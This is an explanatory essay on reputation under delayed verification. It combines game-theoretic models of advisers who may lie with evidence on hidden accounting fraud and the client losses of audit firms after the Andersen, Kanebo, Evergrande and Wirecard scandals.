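Late results leave buyers relying on outdated beliefs. Suppose the surveyor is wrong in both April and May. With prompt checks, the April buyer is 90% sure of her honesty, the May buyer is 69% sure, and the June buyer, at 36%, goes elsewhere. With N = 3, the buyers from April to July are all 90% sure, the August buyer is 69% sure, and the September buyer goes elsewhere, so buyers rely on five surveys instead of two. In general, N + 1 buyers rely on her at the old level of trust before the first error can affect anyone's decision.

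When checks are prompt, a strategic surveyor who is wrong 40% of the time makes about nine surveys on average, three or four of them wrong, before the belief in her honesty first falls below 50%. Each period of lag adds one survey to that total, so she makes about twelve with N = 3, almost five of them wrong, and about twenty with N = 11, eight of them wrong. A slow liar gains much less from the lag, since three extra surveys add little to the hundreds she can already make.

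Honest surveyors sometimes lose their business too. At these error rates, and with prompt checks, the belief that they are honest eventually falls below 50% for about 7% of them through bad luck, and they cannot recover if nobody hires them again. A lag gives them a second chance, because when the September buyer goes elsewhere, the results for June, July and August are still to come. If the first two are good, the belief would rise back to 56%. The chance of this is 81% for an honest surveyor and 36% for a strategic one.

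### What a patient adviser can secure

So far, the strategic surveyor's error rate has been fixed, but in equilibrium she chooses it and buyers anticipate her choice. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Fudenberg and Levine prove that in every equilibrium of such games, a patient long-lived player can secure nearly the payoff of someone who really is committed to some way of behaving. This holds if listeners think that commitment possible and if the results, even noisy ones, reveal over time how the player behaves.

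A strategic adviser can always imitate an honest one. Listeners who refuse to rely on her must expect dishonest reports, and therefore frequent bad results. If she reports honestly, bad results are rarer than they expect, and each such surprise raises their belief that she is honest by nature, so they can't keep being surprised forever. Pei makes this argument precise with a limit on listeners' total prediction error that depends on how likely they initially thought the honest type was.

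Take the check with p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, which is too noisy to keep a surveyor honest by threats alone when g = 1. Buyers who refuse to rely on her think that she is at least as likely to be dishonest as honest, so they expect a bad result at least 40% of the time. If she is honest, the true rate is 30%. The standard measure of the gap between the two forecasts is

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) ≈ 0.0216.

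If the initial belief in an honest type is μ, these gaps can add up to no more than −ln μ on average. An adviser who is always honest therefore meets at most −ln μ/0.0216 refusals on average. That is about 5 when buyers start 90% sure and 213 when they start 1% sure. Even if all the refusals come at the beginning, her average payoff is at least:

| Initial belief that she is honest by nature | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
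|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.81 |

The condition that results reveal the adviser's conduct requires checks to continue even while listeners are ignoring her. A forecaster who publishes every month meets it, because anyone can compare her forecasts with events. But a surveyor whom nobody hires produces no results to check, so if buyers start out thinking she is probably dishonest, she may never get the chance to prove otherwise.

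Listeners also need to know how reliable the checks are. Deb and Ishii (2025) ask what happens when they don't. In their example, a company that makes honest investments in green products may struggle to convince consumers who distrust the labels certifying such products, even when the label is reliable.

A high payoff for the adviser does not guarantee honesty either. Buyers will rely on a surveyor who is honest just over half the time. If they think a surveyor might be committed to being honest at exactly that rate, a patient strategic surveyor can secure a payoff close to 1 + g/2 by imitating that behavior, which is more than she would earn by always being honest.

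### Why the reputation runs out

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove what looks like the opposite. If the long-lived player is strategic, the short-lived players' belief that she is committed eventually goes to zero in every equilibrium. The theorem holds at any discount factor. It requires that every result can follow any conduct, that results identify conduct in the long run, that the short-lived players have a single best response to the committed type, and that the committed behaviour would not be an equilibrium if the game were played once. Honest reporting meets this last condition whenever the adviser would gain by lying to a listener who trusts her.

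The proof is by contradiction. Suppose listeners' belief that the adviser is honest settled above zero. They would then have stopped learning, which is possible only if a strategic adviser's results look like an honest one's. They would expect honest reports from either type and would rely on the adviser whatever the next result was. But since the next result could not hurt her, a strategic adviser would lie, and her results would then differ from an honest one's.

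When buyers are 99.9% sure that the surveyor is honest, an error lowers their belief only to 99.6%, which is too small a drop for any buyer to turn her away. The deterrent to lying is therefore weak. Each lie barely harms her reputation, but repeated lies eventually reveal that she is dishonest. With perfect checks, the first lie would expose her, and that threat can keep her honest and preserve her reputation forever.

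Once the listener stops believing that the adviser may be an honest type, only the threat of losing trust keeps the adviser honest. Cripps and colleagues show that play then comes to resemble an equilibrium of the game without honest types. For the surveyor with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, that equilibrium could still involve a good deal of honesty, with an average payoff of up to 0.89, but with p = 0.3 it is babbling. Under a further technical assumption, they also construct equilibria in which the players almost certainly end up permanently in a one-off outcome such as babbling.

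The two theorems are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Fudenberg and Levine fix the initial belief and consider advisers who are patient enough for that belief, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix the adviser's patience and let time pass. At δ = 0.99, an initial belief of 90% guarantees the surveyor 0.95. As her lies add up, the belief falls, and at 1% it guarantees her only 0.12. She would need to be far more patient to restore the original guarantee, but her δ is still 0.99.

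Her payoff at the start can still be high because she discounts the distant future. At δ = 0.99 with monthly surveys, everything after the first 500 months accounts for less than 1% of her total. Buyers who arrive in month 501 don't discount that month as she does. Cripps and colleagues point out that short-lived players may care a great deal about when they arrive, and that an outside observer often doesn't know how old a relationship is. A sequel, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), covers the case where the long-lived player can't tell what the others believe about her.

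They suggest that lasting reputations need a source of fresh uncertainty, such as a chance that the adviser's type changes. If there were a 1% chance each month that a new surveyor had quietly taken over the firm, and nine in ten newcomers were honest, the client's belief that the surveyor is honest could never fall below 0.9%. At the error rates above, twelve accurate surveys in a row would bring it back over 50%. An audit firm whose partners retire may be able to rebuild trust this way, though the turnover will also make clients less sure of a good firm.

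### Advisers who mind lying, but not enough

Committed types are convenient but unrealistic, since few people would stay honest no matter what they could gain by lying. Pei instead gives each sender a fixed cost of lying, c, which only that sender knows, on a scale where persuading the listener is worth 1. In the main model every c is below 1, so every sender would lie to a listener who believed everything.

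The seller in Best and Quigley's example fits this model. One item in three is good, customers will pay only if at least half of the items described as good really are, and each customer can see whether earlier claims were true. If customers knew the seller's cost of lying, he could earn at most 1/3 per period, however patient he was, which is what he earns by being honest. If they don't know it, the most that a very patient seller can earn is

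s × [1 + (C − c)/(2s + C(1 − 2s))],

where s is the share of good items and C is the highest cost of lying that customers think possible. For a seller with no scruples at all (c = 0), this comes to 0.53 if C is 0.5 and 0.64 if C is 0.9. As C approaches 1 it approaches 2/3, the most he could earn if he could bind himself in advance to a policy of partial honesty. A seller with the highest possible cost gains nothing from the uncertainty, because there is nobody more scrupulous for him to imitate.

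Customers' willingness to pay limits how often he can lie. While they trust him, he can describe at most s/(1 − s) of the poor items as good, which here is half. If he described more of them as good, most of the items he calls good would be poor.

The unscrupulous seller can keep this up even though customers learn something about him from each lie they fall for. In Pei's equilibrium, even the most scrupulous seller sometimes lies, so one lie doesn't prove that a seller is unscrupulous. The unscrupulous seller rebuilds his reputation by admitting that some items are poor, and lies without fail only when customers are almost certain that he is the scrupulous type.

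The adviser does best if listeners learn slowly. Suppose that each honest admission that an item is poor raises his reputation, measured from a floor, by 5%, and each lie lowers it by 5%. He can then lie about almost 49% of poor items without lowering his reputation over time. If each admission or lie changed it by 50% instead, he could lie about only 37%.

Ethical sellers are those whose cost of lying exceeds 1. Adding some with a very high cost can make things harder for unscrupulous sellers, who need cover from ethical sellers who sometimes lie. If customers think such a seller might exist, moderately ethical sellers can do better by imitating that seller and lying less. Pei finds that unscrupulous sellers can reach their best payoff only if the highest ethical cost, multiplied by the amount by which the lowest exceeds 1, is no more than 2. They can reach it when the only ethical cost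 is 1.5, which gives a product of 0.75, but not when customers also think a cost of 5 is possible, which raises the product to 2.5.

### Do the theorems survive late results?

Fudenberg and Levine, Cripps and colleagues, and Pei assume that each listener knows the results of every earlier period, so their theorems don't cover pending reports.

The guarantee for a patient adviser extends to a fixed lag but becomes weaker. The reports can be divided into N + 1 threads, as in the folk theorems for late results. Before each report, listeners know all the earlier results in its thread, so the limit on prediction errors applies to each thread separately. The adviser may therefore face up to N + 1 times as many refusals. For the surveyor with p = 0.3, q = 0.5, δ = 0.99 and an initial belief of 90%, the guaranteed payoff falls from 0.95 with prompt results to 0.82 at N = 3 and 0.56 at N = 11. It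 still approaches 1 as δ does. Like the original, this guarantee is for the adviser, and listeners can't use it to work out how many of the pending reports are true.

Reputations probably also disappear when results arrive after a fixed lag, since late results accumulate just as prompt ones do. But the proof by Cripps and colleagues relies on the adviser's reputation being public, so that she can predict her listeners' next move unless they choose at random. When reports are still awaiting verification, she also knows which bad results are coming, and the proof doesn't address that advantage.

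Pei's result is less likely to carry over unchanged. The seller's cycle depends on customers reacting to each lie before the next sale. With a lag, an unscrupulous seller at the top of the cycle could lie N + 1 times before his reputation changed, and customers who expected this would be less willing to trust him at that point. How much he could then earn is an open question.

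## How long do accounting frauds stay hidden, and how many never surface?

Auditors are a good test of the theory because investors act on an audit opinion years before anyone can be sure it was right. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. A clean opinion states that the accounts present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. Auditors offer "reasonable assurance" rather than a guarantee, since they test samples of transactions and depend on records the company supplies.

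A clean opinion on false accounts therefore doesn't prove that the audit was bad. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a global survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people inside organizations. The fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of cases, and made no attempt to hide the fraud in only 11%. External auditors were the first to detect only a few per cent of the frauds, though most cases involved theft, often too small to matter to a large company's accounts. A good forgery can deceive an auditor who follows every rule, so the discovery of false accounts can wrongly suggest that the auditor was careless.

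Yust notes in *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement* that companies rarely admit fraud and that trials almost never prove it. Researchers therefore count lawsuits, corrected accounts and regulators' actions, so most of the fraud they measure is alleged.

### From the first false figure to the news

According to the ACFE, financial statement frauds lasted a median of 24 months before detection, compared with 12 months for all types of fraud. Across all types, one fraud in twenty lasted more than five years. These figures measure the time to discovery, and the public may not hear of a fraud until well after that. Victims referred only 54% of cases to law enforcement, and some of those who didn't refer a case cited fear of bad publicity.

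Frauds that attract regulators seem to last longer. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2023) puts the average period of false reporting at 3.1 years.

The official response takes almost as long again. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, collected the full history of 1,099 cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took action over false accounts. They then measured how long after the first public news each case appeared in four databases that researchers commonly use:

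| First event in the database | Cases | Median delay | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected accounts (US government list) | 290 | 14 days | 187 days |
| Corrected accounts (commercial list) | 188 | 66 days | 242 days |
| Investors' lawsuit | 346 | 23 days | 150 days |
| SEC enforcement release involving accountants | 939 | 991 days | 1,017 days |

The software company Computer Associates followed this pattern closely. It misreported more than $500 million of revenue between 1998 and 2000. The New York Times exposed the practice in April 2001, and the first SEC release of this kind came 998 days later, in January 2004. New information about the case kept appearing until October 2010. Long cases are common. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* that the enforcement period averaged more than 50 months.

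Investors react before the official findings. In 260 of the cases that Karpoff, Koester and colleagues studied, the share price fell by an average of 16% on the day of the first news, and by 7% on the day the government's list first recorded corrected accounts. But the first news is usually about the company, and investors may not learn until much later whether its auditor was careless, dishonest or deceived. The lag that matters for an auditor's reputation could therefore range from about three years to six or more.

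These figures cover only detected frauds, because an undetected fraud has no date of exposure. If only a third of frauds ever surface, the median delay across all frauds is infinite, however quickly that third surfaces. Investigators may also fail to trace a fraud back to its first false entry, which makes it look shorter than it was.

The number of official cases is also a poor guide to the number of frauds, because it depends on how active the regulator is. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* (2025) counted 45 actions in the 2024 fiscal year, 54% of the previous year's total. Fraud is unlikely to have fallen that much in a year.

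### What the fall of Arthur Andersen exposed

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients and had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists also watched these companies closely, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

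Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001, when nobody could have foreseen the extra scrutiny, and that came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. Then

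share of frauds normally detected = (rate of exposed fraud at other companies)/(rate at former Andersen clients).

Auditors helped to expose 21 of these frauds. The published figures imply that 7 were at former Andersen clients (2.0% of them) and 14 at other companies (0.6%), which gives a detection rate of 0.29. Dyck and colleagues repeated the calculation for three other measures of misconduct:

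| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Investors' lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate of the detection rate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the top two rows because a new auditor is most likely to find these kinds of misconduct. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33, they conclude that about 10% were committing securities fraud, detected or not.

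### How far to trust the one-third

The estimate is too low if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this, but the comparison can't rule out a modest difference. 16.4% of Andersen clients later corrected their accounts for those years, against 13.7% of other companies. That gap could easily be due to chance, but if it were real, the estimated detection rate for corrected accounts would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40.

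The new auditors may also have been overcautious, insisting on corrections to accounts that were merely debatable because they wanted to avoid Andersen's fate. Lawyers might also have found it easier to sue a company that had used a discredited auditor. Both effects would inflate the fraud count at former Andersen clients and make normal detection look worse than it was.

Other errors have the opposite effect, making the estimated detection rate too high. Some frauds at Andersen's former clients surely stayed hidden, especially because about a quarter of the clients that changed firms followed their audit partner to the new one. Scrutiny also increased at other companies after Enron. For these reasons, Dyck and colleagues regard one-third as an upper limit on the normal detection rate.

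This estimate is less clearly an upper limit on the chance that a fraud will *ever* surface, because it is based on only the two years or so after Enron. If the scrutiny had just sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, former Andersen clients should have had fewer frauds exposed in later years. Their rates from 2004 to 2006 were not significantly different from those of other companies. This is evidence that the scrutiny did more than speed up discovery, but it isn't decisive, because two of the three measures rest on only about 50 cases each.

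The main estimate is also sensitive to small numbers. With one fewer auditor-exposed fraud at Andersen's former clients, the detection rate in the top row would be 0.34 instead of 0.29. The estimate has also changed between drafts. In the 2014 version of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales concluded that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one large company in seven was committing fraud.

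Other methods give very different answers. Karpoff, Lee and Martin divided the number of enforcement actions by the number of companies that corrected their accounts, which gave a rough detection rate of 40%, or 80% if half of the corrections were innocent. But this method leaves out the frauds that nobody found, because a company that has corrected its accounts has already revealed the problem.

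Alawadhi and colleagues instead used known cases to predict which other companies were misreporting. They estimate that 22.3% of listed companies misreport in an average year, and that regulators eventually sanction only 3.5% of those that start misreporting. Sanction is a much stricter test than exposure, since many frauds reach the newspapers or the courts without one. The estimates imply that about 0.25% of companies a year start misreporting and are later sanctioned, close to the 0.32% of listed companies that faced enforcement each year in the data of Karpoff, Lee and Martin. The main disagreement is therefore about how much misconduct is hidden. Company finance chiefs seem to think there is a lot. Audit Analytics' *The Misrepresentation of Earnings; by Dichev et al* reports that most of those interviewed for one study estimated that one in five companies misrepresents its earnings.

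One-third is a reasonable working figure for exposure, and 3.5% for official sanction.

### Would an audit partner stay honest?

Suppose an audit partner, the senior accountant in charge of an audit, discovers that a client's accounts are false. If she signs anyway, assume that the fraud continues for three years and then has probability q of ending her career after L years. Looking only at reputation, and leaving aside fines and prison, she refuses to sign if

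g(1 + δ + δ²) ≤ qδ^L/(1 − δ).

The left side is her gain from three dishonest opinions, and the right side is the future pay she expects to lose. With q = 1 and L = 3, the condition is the same as the earlier threshold for late but accurate checks.

Assume a discount rate of 10% a year for both the partner and her firm. If she expects to work for ten more years on average, her yearly δ is 0.82. If the firm expects to last another 50, its δ is 0.89. The largest temptation (g) that each would resist is:

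| | Every fraud surfaces (L = 3) | One in three surfaces (L = 3) | One in three surfaces, auditor blamed later (L = 6) | Only official sanctions count: 3.5% (L = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 1.22 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Firm | 2.31 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

Suppose the partner has four equally valuable clients and will lose this one if she refuses to sign. Signing would let her keep four fees instead of three, so g is 1/3. She stays honest, but only narrowly, if the news alone would end her career after three years. At the bottom of the confidence interval for detection (q = 0.24), her limit falls to 0.29, which is below g, so she signs. She also signs if nobody blames her until the official findings come out after six years.

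The same client is worth far less to a firm with 300 clients of equal size, for which g is only about 0.003. If the firm would lose all its business when exposed, it would resist the temptation in every column. A much smaller loss would also deter it. If one fraud in three surfaces after three years, permanently losing one or two other clients is enough. If only official sanctions count, the firm would have to lose about 18. A firm therefore often has good reason to check the work of a partner who would rather sign.

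False alarms weaken the incentives of both. Suppose, pessimistically, that honest auditors unknowingly approve all of the 10% of accounts that are false. If a third of these surface, about one in thirty honest opinions is exposed as wrong, compared with one in three knowingly false opinions. The likelihood ratio ℓ is then 10. The detection rate cancels out, so exposing more frauds would not make each exposure better evidence against the auditor. For that, investigators would have to find out what the auditor knew. If 22.3% of accounts are false, as Alawadhi and colleagues estimate, ℓ falls to 4.5.

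Each of the partner's four clients can set off a false alarm. With prompt checks and ℓ = 10, the best rule would therefore cost her 4 × g/(ℓ − 1), or about 15% of her pay, even if she never knowingly signed a false opinion.

A large firm is harder to judge. With 300 clients, about ten of its honest opinions each year would later prove wrong, and chance alone would vary that number by about three either way. If its partners knowingly approved three more sets of false accounts, only one more would be likely to surface. Frauds also tend to surface together. *Enforcement Waves and Spillovers* (Choi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2023) found that a quarter of 1,286 enforcement actions came in industry waves, including one that hit 19 microchip companies in 42 months. Several failures could have surfaced at once for an honest firm that specialized in microchips.

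## How much business do auditors lose when an old failure comes to light?

A large audit firm has good reason to refuse to give a false opinion if exposure would cost it even a few other clients, and some firms have lost far more than that. In 2006, the Japanese firm ChuoAoyama lost almost a quarter of its listed clients over a fraud at Kanebo, a cosmetics company. But hardly any of them left in the first 18 months after the fraud became public.

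Researchers measure lost trust by counting the clients that change auditors. They also track the share prices of the audit firm's other clients, because investors who doubt an auditor should doubt all the other accounts it has approved.

Both measures also reflect things other than lost reputation. American investors who lose money on false accounts can sue the auditor, so an opinion from a rich firm is partly insurance. A scandal reduces the firm's money as well as damaging its reputation, and its clients' share prices could fall for either reason. Clients may also leave because they expect the firm to close, or because officials have told them to.

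### Andersen's clients and the price of oil

On 10 January 2002, Arthur Andersen admitted that its employees had destroyed documents about the Enron audit. Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell over the next three days, and fell most for clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron. They concluded that investors now thought less of Andersen's audits.

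The average loss was $37.1 million per client, or about $10.5 billion for all 284 clients in the sample. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen’s role in the Enron scandal*, objected that Chaney and Philipich had not allowed for other bad news on the same days, including a sharp fall in the price of oil. Andersen's clients also came from a different mix of industries than its four large rivals' clients. Nelson and colleagues found that the oil price and the industry mix together explain why Andersen's clients did worse than its rivals' clients, and why the Houston clients did worst of all. Two other Enron-related events also gave little support to the idea that Andersen's damaged reputation had hurt its clients.

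The objection is especially strong for Houston, where many companies depend on oil. It removes the best evidence that investors had stopped trusting Andersen, but it doesn't prove that they still trusted the firm.

Client departures are also hard to interpret. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) cites a finding that 95% of the switches away from Andersen came after its criminal indictment in March 2002. *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006) found that clients' share prices also fell on news of the indictment. But by then the firm's survival was in doubt, so even a client happy with its audits would have needed a new auditor.

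Earlier audit failures had damaged Andersen much less than Enron later did. It paid about $354 million in settlements over its audits of Waste Management, Sunbeam and the Baptist Foundation of Arizona. It had begun to lose clients in 2000 and early 2001, before Enron's problems emerged, but it was still one of the five largest audit firms.

The final penalty was also irreversible. Murase, Numata and Takeda (2013) note in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* that the US Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005. The firm had no clients left by then.

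### Where investors could hardly sue

German law limits what investors can recover from auditors, so a scandal there does less damage to the insurance value of an audit. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) examines KPMG's German firm after its client ComROAD, a young technology company, collapsed. KPMG resigned as ComROAD's auditor in February 2002. A special audit then traced much of ComROAD's revenue to fictitious transactions with a sham company in Asia (Koch and Großeastroth, 2022, *Auswirkungen des Wirecard-Skandals auf die Reputation des Abschlussprüfers*). KPMG withdrew its clean opinions on the accounts for 1998 to 2000.

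Weber and colleagues found that the shares of KPMG's other clients fell by 3% around the main events in the scandal, after allowing for market movements. The fall was larger for companies whose investors had a greater need for a good audit. KPMG also lost twice as many clients in 2002 as in an average earlier year.

Most of the clients that left were small and recently listed, like ComROAD. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have dropped them to reduce its own risk. KPMG had announced that it would recheck its audits of all clients on the Neuer Markt, the German stock market for young companies, so it may have distrusted these clients at least as much as they distrusted KPMG.

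Japan offers a cleaner test because investors there hardly ever sued auditors. ChuoAoyama was PwC's Japanese affiliate and one of the country's four largest audit firms. Its client Kanebo overstated income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) in its accounts for 1999 to 2003. Kanebo announced in October 2004 that it had found fraud, and published the full amount in April 2005. Prosecutors arrested four ChuoAoyama auditors that September, and the accused pleaded guilty in March 2006. On 10 May 2006, the regulator ordered the whole firm suspended for two months from July. The order came about six years after the first year of false accounts ended.

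Most Japanese companies choose their auditor at a shareholders' meeting in June, so each year's departures show how clients responded to what they knew by then:

| Annual meeting | What clients knew | ChuoAoyama clients that left | Clients that left other large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | First signs of trouble at Kanebo | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| June 2005 | The full size of the fraud | 1.7% | 1.2% |
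| June 2006 | The guilty pleas and the suspension | 23.7% | 1.2% |

After controlling for size, growth, debt, profitability and other company features, Skinner and Srinivasan still found that a ChuoAoyama client was 23 percentage points more likely to change auditor in the last of these years than it would otherwise have been. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave, while those whose president or chairman was a major shareholder were less likely to. This fits the idea that the companies that most needed outside investors' confidence were the most likely to leave.

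The share-price evidence from Japan is much weaker. Skinner and Srinivasan tested eleven events, and only one had a clear effect. Clients' shares fell by about 2.6% over three days when PwC sent a team from Britain and the United States to reform the firm. They warn that because the news came out gradually, it is hard to say when investors learned of the problem.

### Did clients simply follow their auditors?

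A company that changes audit firms may keep the same auditors, as many of Andersen's former clients did. If ChuoAoyama's clients had done this, their departure would show that they were loyal to individual partners and unconcerned about the quality of those partners' work.

Skinner and Srinivasan could check this because Japanese audit partners sign reports in their own names. They compared the signatures on each company's reports before and after the 2006 suspension. PwC had split ChuoAoyama in two, moving some clients to Aarata, a smaller firm it supervised more closely, and renaming what remained of the firm Misuzu. At least one signing partner stayed the same for 76% of the clients that moved to Aarata and 85% of those that stayed with Misuzu, but for none of the clients that moved to unrelated firms.

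The following year's results show that the method can detect clients who follow their partners. PwC announced in February 2007 that it would close Misuzu, and staff and clients moved together to rival firms. This time, 27% to 53% of clients at the other three large firms had kept a signatory.

### Why clients waited for the regulator

ChuoAoyama had survived scandals before. Chuo, the larger of the two firms that merged to form it in 2000, had audited Yaohan Japan, Yamaichi Securities and Ashikaga Bank, which were all involved in earlier accounting frauds. Official sanctions against auditors had mostly been mild. Even after the news about Kanebo, ChuoAoyama's share of listed companies stayed at about 21% to 22% until spring 2006, according to Murase and colleagues.

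The suspension itself may have pushed out clients that would otherwise have stayed. The law required them to have an auditor at all times, so many had to find a temporary replacement, and by then they had done much of the work of switching. Skinner and Srinivasan accept that some clients may have left for reasons unrelated to quality. They read the official notices of 40 companies that had left and found either no explanation or a standard sentence about the suspension.

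But clients could return after the suspension, and two thirds of the 453 whose decisions Skinner and Srinivasan could date did so, even though the firm's auditors had admitted helping with a fraud. Of those that returned, 199 had hired a temporary auditor and 99 had gone without one for two months. The other 155 left permanently, including about 50 that moved to Aarata.

ChuoAoyama's clients may also have been sensible to wait for the regulator. In 2005 they knew that the firm had approved false accounts, but an honest auditor can do that too, and they did not yet know that its auditors had been accomplices. The guilty pleas and the suspension were much stronger evidence. Both came shortly before the June 2006 meetings, so the annual figures can't show which mattered more.

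If clients wait for a confession or a ruling before leaving, their reason for waiting hardly matters to an auditor considering a false opinion. The relevant delay lasts until the confession or ruling, which in this case came 18 months after the first news of fraud.

### Evergrande: distrust, fear or obligation?

PwC's experience in China shows how hard it can be to tell why clients leave. PwC audited the property developer China Evergrande from its 2009 stock market listing until early 2023, and gave clean opinions on its 2019 and 2020 accounts. Evergrande defaulted in 2021. Wong (2024), in *Beijing slapped PwC China with a multi-million dollar fine*, reports that Chinese authorities found 564 billion yuan (almost $80 billion) of inflated revenue in the 2019 and 2020 accounts.

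The AFRC (2026), Hong Kong's audit regulator, found that the auditors knew about the misreporting. They had visited building sites and seen that properties were unfinished, but still accepted records that described them as ready for handover. They also knew that managers were adjusting the accounts to reach profit targets, and they let managers replace sites they didn't want inspected.

In 2022, after Evergrande's default, PwC still had more revenue in China than any of its three main rivals. The large client departures came in 2024. According to a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times that July, the clients PwC had lost over six months accounted for 561 million of the 869 million yuan in fees that companies listed on mainland exchanges had paid it in 2023. PwC had not yet been penalized, but a penalty was widely expected because the securities regulator had fined Evergrande's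 mainland business in May. In September, the mainland authorities fined PwC 441 million yuan and suspended its mainland firm for six months.

Many of these clients had to change auditors eventually. State-owned companies in China must do so after eight years, and other companies listed on the mainland after ten. Wong adds that officials had been telling China's biggest companies to phase out all four global audit firms because of worries about data security. PwC would have lost clients under that policy even if its Evergrande audits had been perfect.

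Other clients had reason to fear being left without an auditor, because a company that can't publish its accounts on time may have its shares suspended. Some asked regulators whether they could drop PwC halfway through the financial year, though they may have thought their own audits were excellent.

Distrust is harder to identify as a reason for leaving, partly because the companies gave only vague explanations. The clients that left in early 2024 made up about a fifth of PwC's mainland-listed clients but had paid almost two thirds of the fees, and the largest were state-owned, such as China Life and China Railway. An AI-generated digest published with Caixin's *PwC’s Evergrande Crisis Deepens With Record Hong Kong Settlement and Criminal Probes* (2026) puts the number of mainland-listed clients at fewer than 30, down from 107. According to the digest, the highest-paying clients that remained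 were mostly private or foreign-backed. If distrust had been the main reason for leaving, private companies should have left as quickly as state-owned ones.

Some companies outside the state sector also left. The same digest lists the insurer AIA and the sportswear company Li Ning among more than 20 large clients that left PwC's Hong Kong firm in 2025, after the mainland penalties. The rules for state-owned companies did not apply to those two, so they may well have left because they lost confidence in PwC, though they could also have feared further penalties. Alibaba and Tencent had not left by April 2026.

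Hong Kong imposed its own sanctions that month, more than six years after the end of the first year in question. The AFRC fined PwC HK$300 million and barred it for six months from taking on new listed companies and other "public interest" clients. Existing clients could reappoint it. Any that leave because of this order will do so by choice, so their departures should be better evidence about trust than those that followed the mainland ban.

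### Clients who left EY two years later

Clients sometimes leave an auditor without an official order. The German payments company Wirecard became insolvent in June 2020, a week after its auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it had no evidence for €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts. EY had audited the company since 2009, and the Financial Times had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015.

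Koch and Großeastroth followed 90 of Germany's largest listed companies from 2016 to 2022. None of EY's clients among them left in 2021. Eight, about a third, left in 2022, although no rule required them to change auditor that year. Legal proceedings over the audits were still under way, but a report for a parliamentary inquiry had already described apparent weaknesses in EY's work.

The delay may have been partly because a company must run a formal tender before appointing a new auditor, which can take most of a year. All eight were among the smaller companies in the sample, which can probably change auditors more easily.

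Wirecard was probably not the eight companies' only reason for leaving EY. In 2021, an average of 7.1% of shareholder votes at these companies were against reappointing EY, compared with 1.6% at the clients that stayed. But the gap was already almost as wide before the scandal, at 5.4% and 1.2%. Opposition to EY across all its clients did not rise after Wirecard collapsed. Koch and Großeastroth conclude that the scandal and older dissatisfaction together led to the departures. In a separate survey, 40% of managers said they would not hire EY as auditor, a far higher share than that of shareholder votes against EY or of clients that left.

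EY's loss was also smaller than it looks, because German rules would have forced six of the eight clients to change auditor by 2024 anyway, and the other two by 2028 and 2029. If all eight would otherwise have stayed until those deadlines, EY lost 25 years of audit work in total. At the discount factor of 0.89 used earlier for a firm, and with equal fees, that is about equal to losing two or three clients permanently. A loss of that size would be just enough to deter a firm from approving a three-year fraud if one fraud in three surfaced, but not if only official sanctions counted.

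EY's legal position remains unsettled more than six years after Wirecard's insolvency. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected investors' appeals against a Munich ruling of February 2025, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). The investors had hoped to settle their claims against EY in a single model case, but the court held that the old law on such cases does not cover claims against auditors (Schebitz, *Wirecard*, 2026). The court did not decide whether EY owes them anything. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that the investors' lawyers welcomed the ruling because they can now resume individual lawsuits that had been on hold. A verdict in the four-year Munich criminal trial over Wirecard's collapse is due on 14 January 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard* (2026).

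### Failures that cost little

Researchers tend to study the audit failures that attracted the most attention, so their findings exaggerate the usual loss of business. Skinner and Srinivasan describe an earlier study of British audit failures between 1987 and 1994, which found that clients generally stayed with the auditor afterwards.

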